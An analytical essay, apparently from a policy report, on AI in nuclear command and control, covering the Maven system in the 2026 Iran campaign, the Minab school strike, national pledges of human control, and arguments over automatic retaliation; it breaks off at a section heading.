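His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, puts more emphasis on speed. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), he said AI was letting his staff "accelerate decision loops" faster than adversaries could. He promised to be very deliberate about technology for nuclear forces and to keep a human in the loop. He and the head of Transportation Command described mostly logistical uses, such as routing aircraft and predicting how weather and sea states would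 affect movements.

Cotton's phrase suggests giving a leader more time to think, while Correll's suggests acting before an opponent can. In August 2026 Correll warned that AI might help adversaries speed up their cyberattacks and targeting, leaving less time for decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. A Russian or Chinese commander could reasonably say the same about the American software Correll had praised in June.

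### Influence through conventional systems

Paul Scharre doubted in the 2025 debate that AI would give leaders more time. In June 2026, he and Michael Depp judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They added that progress had not stopped, for example in the cybersecurity of NC3 (Scharre and Depp, 2026).

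The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the danger lies in supposedly non-nuclear work. It focuses on "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes on launchers to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. AI increasingly helps to predict launches and find the launchers. A president might therefore face a proposal for a pre-emptive strike based on an AI forecast, before early-warning systems had detected anything.

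The New Republic's main example is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making". Rhombus also reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 25,000 of them (78%) were accurate. The magazine doubts that this accuracy is good enough for a decision that could start a nuclear war.

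The figure means little unless one knows what the product was predicting. If North Korea launched missiles on 20 days of a year, someone who predicted "no launch" every day would be right about 95% of the time and would miss every launch. Correct predictions on hard questions would be much more useful. Rhombus says its software once calmed a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation. If the company's claim is true, forecasting can also prevent a pre-emptive strike.

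The New Republic cites contracts and commanders' statements showing that the technology exists and that the military wants it, but does not show that an AI forecast has influenced a decision about nuclear weapons. Its argument is compatible with Scharre and Depp's because they were describing the Pentagon's priorities, and conventional tools can affect nuclear decisions without being a nuclear priority.

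*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that integrating NC3 is one of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for joint command and control. AI is central to the part of that strategy that organises and analyses incoming information. Transportation Command also uses AI to generate options that Correll can use to develop his own plans faster. These are options for moving forces, but a plan that looks easy to supply is more likely to reach the final list.

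Indirect influence could also make nuclear weapons less necessary. On ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, imagined an American plan to destroy a mobile missile launcher hidden in a forest. Planners unsure of its position might assign two or three nuclear weapons to it. They might not need any nuclear weapons if a conventional weapon already circling nearby could find and hit the launcher.

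The launcher's owner would see the same improvement as a threat. A state that expects to lose its launchers to conventional weapons has a reason to launch early, or to let local commanders decide whether to launch. The New Republic quotes General Shanahan calling the widespread use of AI to track other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing". Whether Vaddi's example reduces the danger therefore depends partly on how confident the other side remains that enough of its weapons would survive.

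### Russia and China

Russia's Soviet-era Perimeter is the best-known system for automatic retaliation, or "dead hand". Published accounts generally describe sensors that detect nuclear explosions, a check for lost contact with the high command, and a small crew in a bunker who could then send the launch orders. Outsiders cannot be sure how much of it would work without the crew.

The usual argument for such a system is that leaders who know retaliation is assured can wait when a warning is doubtful. In that sense Perimeter gives them more time, but only by passing the final decision to a crew or a machine if they die. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, raises a different problem because it is a weapon, not a decision aid. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist who spoke alongside Vaddi, said that the United States worried about Poseidon being used accidentally.

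Information about newer AI in either country is much harder to obtain. Vaddi called the way each military is integrating AI "a well-kept secret". China and the United States agreed in 2024 that people should control nuclear use, but the statement described no equipment or procedures that outsiders could check.

### AI in the Iran campaign

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the nearest thing to an operational test of these decision aids. Its main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

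Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Combining information and generating options are two ways an aid could support a nuclear decision.

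In earlier conflicts, staff could need hours to list proposed targets and check that each one suited the operation's aims. Maven helped reduce much of that work to minutes, according to officials cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Tucker's (2026) *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* describes a newer tool that would cut the time further.

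The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people worked on the targets in parallel, and some of the preparation took place before the war. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither figure shows how many suggestions staff rejected, which would be a simple indication of how carefully they checked.

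Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Officials' accounts of the first day suggest that these people had less time than usual to decide.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of October, the Pentagon had not released its report and said the investigation was continuing. Most of what is known about its findings comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

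These officials agree most clearly that the data was old. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound, and American databases still listed it as a military site. Satellite images from 2017 show walls and separate entrances, and images from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an intelligence analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets. Later reviews of the building did not correct that database.

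Human reviewers then missed the error. The Pentagon had cut the teams that map civilian life around possible targets, and none of their members looked at the Minab site before the attack. It is unclear whether anyone asked image analysts to compare new photographs with old ones. Without that comparison, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

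Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school* reports that officials told the New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike and that human error probably had. But Bloomberg later reported that the Pentagon's investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to it. Some staff at the responsible command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not.

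Both accounts can be true. The wrong label came from people and databases, and no public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. AI reportedly contributed because staff trusted it to do a check it did not do. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If that was the agreed division of work, some Maven users had misunderstood who was responsible for what. No one has shown that the strike happened only because of AI, since a hurried staff working from the same database could have approved the same target.

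These accounts describe an error of omission, which the experiments on aircraft recognition and the North Korean crisis could not measure. Staff seem to have taken the lack of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong. The unconnected note from 2019 also resembles the Norwegian notice of 1995, which reached Moscow but not the radar crews. Faster software could not have corrected the record in either case without access to the office that held the right information.

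### From targeting to nuclear warning

Investigators can count how often a conventional targeting system misidentifies a building or vehicle, and developers can correct the system. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Testers could calculate these figures only because they had many objects whose identity they already knew.

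Nuclear warning offers nothing comparable. Suppose a system wrongly assessed 1% of cases. In 1,000 independent cases, investigators would expect about ten errors, and usually between four and sixteen. In four cases, the number of threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, they would find no errors about 96% of the time. But they would also find none about 41% of the time if the system were wrong in 20% of cases, so four cases without an error could not reliably distinguish a 1% error rate from a 20% one.

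The decisions also differ. In Iran, staff used Maven to choose among thousands of places to attack, and commanders could postpone a doubtful target while they continued with the others. A president who receives a missile warning has to judge whether one event is real and what a foreign government intends by it. Maven's speed at drawing up target lists is almost no evidence of how well it could help with that judgment, and its failure at Minab is equally weak evidence of how often a warning system would fail.

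How the Minab error went undetected is more relevant, because it did not depend on the type of weapon. Nuclear planners also work from stored information about targets, and warning officers may also assume that software has checked something it has not. The Minab record had been wrong for years, through several reviews, before the strike led Palantir to add a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. The function has reportedly found some anomalies already.

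## What governments have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly backed human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea. In 2021, a US national commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons".

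The texts differ in what they require a person to control. Some cover only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, while others also cover the information that informs the decision and the steps that carry it out. This matters because armed forces use AI mostly for information and planning. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Admiral Correll, who told Congress in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's [US Strategic Command's] mission".

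### The wording

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in August 2022, in a joint paper submitted to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" includes warnings, assessments and lists of options, and "executing" includes transmitting the order and launching the weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 used almost the same words for the president's decisions, and applied them to ending nuclear use as well as starting it.

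The Trump administration repeated the promise in shorter form in May 2026, in its report to the next review conference. The new wording retains a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, but omits "all actions critical to". Although "in all cases" sounds stricter, the new promise may be weaker. The 2022 wording requires a person at every critical action, while the 2026 wording could allow a government to involve one person at some point in informing a decision and another at some point in executing it. The drafters may only have wanted to shorten the sentence.

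Neither American text explains what it means for a human to be in the loop when a system provides information. The Pentagon's 2012 definition covers weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets. For a threat assessment, the natural equivalent would be software that cannot send its conclusion to the president until an officer has approved it.

The statement Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024 is much narrower. It affirms the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" but does not mention informing or executing that decision. The wording would allow AI to advise each president as long as the president made the final choice, although Chatham House describes the statement as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions.

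In Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions. This covers carrying out an order but not how the president came to give it.

China's white paper of November 2025 says that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. A leader who barely examined a decision could still meet the first requirement. Russia's report to the 2026 conference says, in an unofficial translation, that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders.

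In February 2026 India's foreign secretary said that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". In October India's delegate told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The October statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and replaces "will" with "should", though a speech to a committee may not reflect a deliberate change of policy.

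Of these national statements, only Pakistan's refers to "meaningful human control". It supports the principle and urges all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that term means the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so Pakistan was asking more of them than it explicitly promised itself. But Pakistan also endorsed the document from a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI, which repeats the broad formula about human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

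### Three uses of AI

Three hypothetical cases illustrate the differences. In the first, an AI writes the threat assessment and sends it to the leader without an officer checking it. In the second, an AI ranks the options, and the leader takes the top one without anyone reviewing the ranking. In the third, an AI relays the leader's authenticated order to the launch crews, who still have to turn their keys.

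| Text | Key wording | AI writes the assessment | AI ranks the options | AI relays the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | Bars | Bars | Bars |
| US posture review, 2022 | The same phrase, with a human "in the loop" | Bars | Bars | Bars |
| US treaty report, 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing" | Bars | Unclear | Permits |
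| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Control over "the decision to use" | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution" | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | "ultimate responsibility" | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Russian treaty report, 2026 | "a decisive role" | Permits | Unclear | Permits |
| Indian statements, 2026 | Control over nuclear "decisions" | Permits | Permits | Permits |
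| Pakistani statement | "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | Only if the leader can question it | Only if the leader can question it | Permits |

Government lawyers could dispute several of these readings because the texts don't define their main terms. The 2026 American report is unclear on the ranking because an officer who had checked the original warning might count as the human who informed the president. Both that report and section 1638 permit the relay because the launch crew could count as the human who executes the order. If software fired the missiles itself after the president's order, the launch would conflict with section 1638 but not with the Biden–Xi statement, since a human had made the decision.

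If an officer signed the assessment, a planner looked over the ranking and an operator pressed "send", every text in the table, even the strictest, would permit all three uses, at least where the leader could still question the advice. None of the texts specifies how long the officer should spend on the assessment or what else the officer should see. People also approved the targets on the first day of the Iran campaign, and they missed the outdated record on the Minab school.

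The ranked list of options is the hardest case to regulate because the leader does make the decision. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, would regulate an earlier step by barring AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or choosing new ones during a nuclear war. His rule would keep some AI-generated options off the list, but it would also prohibit uses that might reduce deaths, such as finding a strike option that would kill fewer civilians.

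### What binds in law

Section 1638 is the only legislation among these texts. It states a policy on what AI "should not" compromise, and its passage on human action contains no prohibition or penalty. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed a stronger bill, which would deny federal money to fully autonomous nuclear command systems. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) argues that putting human oversight into American law is essential but not enough, and also recommends research on AI safety and confidence-building measures with China.

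The other documents are political commitments, which a government can drop without breaking a law. The 2022 promise still outlasted a change of president and party in Washington, although the Trump administration has been trying to speed up the military's adoption of AI. But the published version of a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI omits the draft's statement that governments should maintain human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions.

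### Votes and talks

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mexico had proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the committee vote on 6 November was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions.

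Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the other three as Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Four of the governments that voted against the text, which demanded human control, had promised such control or soon would again.

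The resolution calls for more than these governments have promised. Its operative paragraphs, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demand human control and oversight over nuclear command systems as a whole. They urge the nuclear powers to publish doctrines that put this into practice and to report voluntarily on how they do it. They also say the arrangement would last until nuclear weapons are eliminated, a goal these governments accept in principle but resist when it comes to specifics. Any of these points could explain a vote against it. Britain and France did not oppose a broader resolution on military AI that the Assembly adopted the same day, so they were evidently willing to discuss the technology.

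General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, even when they use the word "demands". This one is also looser than the 2022 promise in one respect. An arrangement with a human on the loop, where a person watches an automated relay and can interrupt it, might comply because that person provides "oversight".

The resolution put the subject on the agenda for the session that began in September 2026, allowing the Assembly to vote on it again. In November Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said that his country was still pursuing the initiative and that AI must never make the decision where weapons of mass destruction are involved, according to La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026). In December the parties to the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal. There were 75 of them, according to Zócalo's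 *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the treaty conference.

The nuclear powers have made little progress toward joint commitments. The 2026 review conference of the Nonproliferation Treaty ended in May without a consensus document, the third in a row to do so. Kimball says that the five nuclear powers had passages removed that would have committed them to disarmament negotiations, or even to urgent discussions. The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue", but it did not win consensus either. The American and Russian reports to the conference therefore remain separate national statements. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a UN exchange on military AI in Geneva in June as the first of its kind.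 Kimball considers the exchange inconclusive.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball urged Presidents Trump and Xi to start talks on nuclear risks and on AI in nuclear weapons systems at their September summit in Washington. After the summit the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help if one side's software caused an alarming event, but it does not limit what either side puts into its nuclear command system. Earlier contacts are not encouraging, since Guerra reports that Beijing held up nuclear talks after the Biden–Xi statement by insisting on preconditions, including American concessions on Taiwan.

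### Undefined terms and limits that nobody can check

In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint and said the human decision-maker is responsible for any use of force. But it opposed putting the terms "meaningful human control", predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability into international agreements because, it said, international law does not clearly define them.

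The objection is partly right. The Arms Control Association, which wants stronger commitments, also finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations. Two governments could both promise meaningful control when one meant that a person would have ten minutes with the raw data and the other meant that a person would sign the order. But Russia's own phrase, "a decisive role", is also vague, and negotiators could address the problem by defining the terms. They could start by agreeing which cases, such as the three above, the promise covers.

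In September 2026, according to Excélsior's *Armas que deciden*, the United States and Russia insisted on changes that removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from a text on autonomous weapons. The group negotiating the text works by consensus, so either country could have blocked it altogether. The group deals with conventional weapons, but the same governments would negotiate any nuclear agreement.

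Even clear definitions would not help if nobody could check compliance, and Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, argues that limits on AI in nuclear command cannot be verified. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot tell from those images whether an officer in a bunker wrote an assessment or merely approved one written by software. An inspector allowed into the bunker could watch the officer work, but the host could install different software the next day. No nuclear power is likely to admit the inspector anyway, because knowledge of how its command system works would help an enemy disable it.

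Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts, and his September article adds independent audits. The reports would depend on the honesty of the states writing them, and national auditors would reassure their own government much more than a rival. He also wants warning and launch software that uses AI to stay physically disconnected from launch authority. Inspectors could confirm a physical disconnection more easily than they could check code, but a state could reconnect the systems after the inspectors leave.

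A promise that nobody can verify may still hold if breaking it brings little benefit. A state that secretly let a computer launch its missiles would risk a mistaken launch and gain no deterrence, since its rivals would not know about it. If it announced the system to frighten them, it would reveal the violation. This reasoning is much weaker for decision aids, because faster assessments and better target lists are useful even when kept secret. Limits on automatic launch are therefore more likely to hold without inspection than limits on AI that informs a leader.

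### The case for automatic retaliation

Not everyone thinks a human should always make the final decision. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises the reasoning. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so a surprise attack might destroy the command system before the president could order retaliation. An enemy that believed this might be tempted to attack, and an automatic system would remove the temptation by making retaliation certain.

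The worry about time is reasonable. If a president has at best six minutes to decide, a weapon that arrives with less warning could leave no time at all. Assured retaliation could also let leaders wait to find out whether a doubtful alarm is real.

The Soviet Perimeter system is a weak precedent for a fully automatic one, because an officer in a bunker had to take the last step. Guerra calls it semi-autonomous and treats it as a case of authority delegated in advance. By Schwartz and Horowitz's account, someone also had to turn it on first. It then responded only to explosions, so a false radar or satellite warning alone would not have set it off, and none of the four false alarms of 1979 to 1995 would have met its conditions. A single real explosion and a communications failure might have met them. The officer would then have had to judge, with almost no information, whether there was still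 a war to fight.

Russia's promise of strict oversight by its highest leaders fits Perimeter badly, because the officer receives authority only when those leaders have gone silent. The Biden–Xi statement does not say when the human decision has to take place, so a leader who switched on an automatic system during a crisis could claim to have decided already. As Schwartz and Horowitz point out, people still design such a system, activate it and perhaps choose not to override it. A promise that required a new human decision for each use would rule out the leader's claim.

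A simple inequality expresses the bargain that automatic retaliation offers. If a nuclear attack and a mistaken launch are equally bad, the system is worth having only when:

reduction in the yearly chance of attack > yearly chance of a mistaken launch

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and that the system would halve it. To do more good than harm, the system would have to launch by mistake less than once in 2,000 years on average. To be 95% confident of that from its operating record alone, engineers would need about 6,000 years without a mistaken launch. They could also test components and run simulations, but only for failures that somebody had thought of. If existing submarines had already reduced the chance of an attack to 1 in 10,000 a year, the system could reduce it very little further and would have to be even safer.

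### Whether automated threats are more frightening

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a related claim, that a nuclear threat is more believable when a machine would carry it out. A leader who threatens a nuclear-armed enemy may be bluffing, because retaliation would be ruinous. A computer does not factor in retaliation unless someone has programmed it to. A leader who hands it the decision is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

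The British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. At first, Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft. In two later versions, he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries. He kept control of the launch in one version, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically as soon as Russia's warning sensors detected missiles or strike aircraft.

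Making the threat explicit clearly affected public opinion. In the first experiment, 35% thought after the vague warning that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. The additional effect of automation was less consistent.

| Automated threat compared with human-controlled threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
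|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.56 points higher, not significant |
| Opposition to crossing the line | Higher (20% "strongly opposed", against 10.9%) | Higher, not significant | Higher by 0.18 on a 7-point scale |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use by mistake | About 13 points higher | Higher | 1.61 points higher, not significant |

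Only participants in the first experiment were told explicitly that a computer would make the final decision. The members of Parliament, who come closest to real decision-makers, barely changed their estimates of the danger when the threat was automated, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line, a difference of ten or eleven people. With three outcomes tested at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 14% if the outcomes were independent, so this result needs to be replicated.

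The figures for mistaken launches also complicate the theory. A threat should work by making defiance more dangerous than compliance. In the first experiment, automation raised the estimated danger of a launch by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 if it stayed behind it. The advantage of complying therefore did not grow. Among the members of Parliament it shrank slightly, from about 12 points to 11, yet they became more willing to comply.

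Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members of Parliament may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the machine, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to voters. Either could be true even if no one believed that a computer was more likely to carry out the threat.

These experiments offer little support for Lowther and McGiffin's argument. Lowther and McGiffin wanted to deter a nuclear attack on the United States, while the fictional Putin in the experiments used automation to protect a conquest. His system also launched on a sensor reading, which makes it far more prone to accidents than one that waits for nuclear explosions. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, but real governments would seldom be that certain. Schwartz and Horowitz say their findings are not a reason to adopt such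 systems. They worry that the findings give aggressive states a motive to adopt them, and suggest international limits as one answer.

### Other ways to ensure retaliation

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argued more broadly against automation in the journal *Survival* in 2026. According to a summary by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, he argues that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess, all of which involve people, and that doubt, fear and caution help to keep the peace even though they look like defects in a decision-maker.

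Orlando's most useful example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when a radar station in Greenland warned NORAD of a Soviet missile attack with a computed probability of 99.9%. Before NORAD told the president, the station explained that its new radar had picked up echoes from the Moon as it rose over Norway. A system that launched automatically at 99% would have started a war. The example therefore counts more against automatic launch based on warnings than against the Perimeter design, which waits for explosions and would not have launched.

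Like Scharre, he argues that AI copes badly with new situations. Some of his evidence is dated, such as GPT-4's failure to explain its reasoning, but the lack of data on nuclear war is a problem for newer models too.

Hacking adds a further risk. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which experienced players could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. An automatic system is meant to remove the temptation to strike first, but an enemy that believed it could switch the system off might likewise be tempted to do so.

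Submarines and delegated launch authority are two older ways to address Lowther and McGiffin's worry without giving the decision to a machine. Submarines can hide for months, which makes it less important to retaliate within minutes. Someone with the authority to order a launch must still survive, and delegation makes that more likely. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorized officers to launch in certain circumstances. An officer can notice that a single explosion was an accident, or that the two sides have already agreed to a ceasefire, and hold back.

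Delegation carries a serious risk, because each additional person with authority could misuse it or panic. It also makes retaliation less certain than a machine would, because an officer might refuse to launch. Whether this is a defect depends on how often the officer would be right to refuse. Refusal would defeat the purpose of delegation after a real attack, but it would be the only thing preventing a war after a mistaken signal.

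Orlando doubts that any ban on AI launch decisions could be guaranteed. He says this uncertainty strengthens deterrence, because an attacker who suspects that retaliation may be automatic will hesitate. If he is right, a state can get some of the benefit of a dead hand without building one, but that benefit shrinks as its promises of human control become more convincing.

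## What human authority requires of design, training and procedure

Lin describes a chain of command that would satisfy several of the official promises and still leave a leader with almost no control. Software processes the satellite and radar data and sends the leader a high-confidence recommendation, with nobody else involved. The leader is a human in the loop but has no other source of information, and so cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

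Drills could measure whether a leader's approval is a real decision. Suppose staff mix sound recommendations with unsound ones, and a leader approves 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones. That leader's approval would be almost no evidence that a recommendation was sound.

A leader needs enough time to hear the evidence, ask at least one question and get an answer that could change the choice. The leader must also understand the evidence well enough to say what the warning is based on and what would show it to be false. The options must include real alternatives, at least one of which is not a strike and is ready for somebody to carry out. The leader must be free to refuse, and nothing should proceed without the leader's approval. If the leader distrusts the decision aid and switches it off, staff must still be able to assess the warning, contact other governments and transmit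 an order.

These five conditions conflict because explaining evidence and discussing alternatives both take time. An aid that saved two minutes by hiding its sources could leave the leader with less control than before.

### Which uses leave time to check

Thirty specialists in nuclear policy and AI met in Washington in February 2025 to discuss where AI might be used in nuclear command. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), presenters worried more about outputs that support a rapid decision and nobody can check than about outputs that people can check without time pressure.

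Lin considers a use of AI less risky if mistakes do little harm, companies already do something similar, people have time to review the output, they can check it against known facts, the rest of the system works without it, and an independent safeguard can limit the worst failure. Some of the entries below are based on his own examples, and the others are judgements that a specialist could dispute.

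| Criterion | Predicting when parts will fail | Drafting strike plans in peacetime | Assessing a missile warning | Recommending a response during an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| People have time to review | Yes | Yes | Very little | Very little |
| Known facts for comparison | Yes | Partly | For launches, but not for intentions | No |
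| The rest works without it | Yes | Yes | Only if staff keep the separate sensor feeds | Only if staff can still brief the options |
| Independent safeguard | Yes | Later review | Only if another sensor can contradict it | Only the leader's refusal |

Lin advises policymakers to see how many of the criteria a use meets, though he says that no common scale can compare them. A simple count could mislead, because warning software might meet four of the six criteria and still be capable of starting a war. Time to review an output helps only if somebody uses it, and the error about the school in Minab persisted for years.

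Participants at the Washington meeting considered early warning one of the lower-stakes uses because the United States already uses rule-based software to merge early-warning data from several command centres. They worried more about planning, targeting and decision support. That ranking seems to understate the risk in early warning, since every later step depends on it and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 both began in older, simpler equipment.

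Some uses of AI could strengthen human control. The Pentagon requires continuous checks on people who work with nuclear weapons, including their finances, health and conduct. Lin suggests that AI could sort this information and flag concerns for human review, or recognise authorised staff by the way they walk. A mistaken flag would be unfair to the person, but colleagues would have days to correct it.

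### Requirements for the equipment

The five conditions lead to nine requirements. A classified rule may already cover some of those listed as proposals.

| Requirement | Condition it mainly serves | Public status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No technical path from the aid to launch orders | Freedom to refuse | People write and carry out orders today; a rule against connecting an aid is a proposal |
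| Waiting and communicating on every list of options | Real alternatives | Proposal, though the president may always wait |
| Uncertainty and data origin on the display | Intelligible evidence | A 2026 request for bids asks for both in one warning system |
| Independent confirmation | Intelligible evidence | Partly in place: two types of sensor feed one integrated system |
| A human judgement recorded before the machine's | Intelligible evidence | Proposal |
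| Training on the aid's failures | Freedom to refuse | Proposal |
| A second person able to object | Freedom to refuse | A rule for handling and launching weapons, but not for the president |
| Rehearsal without the aid | Working fallback | Proposal |
| Testing, security and fail-safe reviews | All five | One independent review, which ended in 2024; regular reviews are a proposal |

None of the nine is mainly a way to gain time, because no feature of an aid can add much of it.

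If the aid has no technical path to the launch orders, a wrong assessment can lead to a launch only if a person believes it. If the two were connected, a software fault or an intruder could turn the aid's output into an order. Participants at the Washington meeting worried that AI would spread from one military system to another as staff found new uses for it, and discussed keeping it on physically separate equipment. Separation is easy today because people already write and send the order, but it does not stop a leader from accepting bad advice, which is probably the greater danger.

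Waiting and communicating should appear beside the strike options in the same format, with a named person ready to place the call. This would help leaders who might otherwise launch because nobody mentioned the alternative, as some of Weiner's survey respondents apparently did. It might also make waiting easier to defend. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) report that workshop participants thought leaders might escalate for fear of looking hesitant. A president who chose an option the military had prepared would share responsibility for it. In a real attack, however, delay could lead to the loss of weapons, and an enemy might use a conversation to gain time.

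The European Leadership Network's workshop gives only weak evidence about what would reduce such biases. Groups played the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. They had ordinary intelligence and diplomacy in the first round, and the organisers added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption in the second. These continued in the third round, and an AI warned players where bias might enter their thinking, without recommending any action. The report contains participants' reflections but no measured effects. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so practice alone could explain any improvement in the third.

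Showing uncertainty and the origin of data protects against false precision and against counting one piece of evidence twice. Wording and colour matter too. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts a green box labelled "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one labelled "missile launch preparation detected", either of which could describe the same satellite image. At the European workshop, clear graphics made the software's output look credible even when players could not see how it reached its conclusions. Detail takes time to read, so a president might see a single line, such as "one satellite, no radar yet, next evidence in four minutes", while officers had the rest.

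Independent confirmation would keep a single fault from appearing to be confirmed by a second source. Separate sensor feeds served this purpose in 1979, but maintaining them is expensive. Commands would also need separately built software and staff who can read both systems, and the systems would sometimes disagree. A second AI trained on the same data would be cheaper, but its agreement would be much weaker evidence.

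### Why a model's explanation may be wrong

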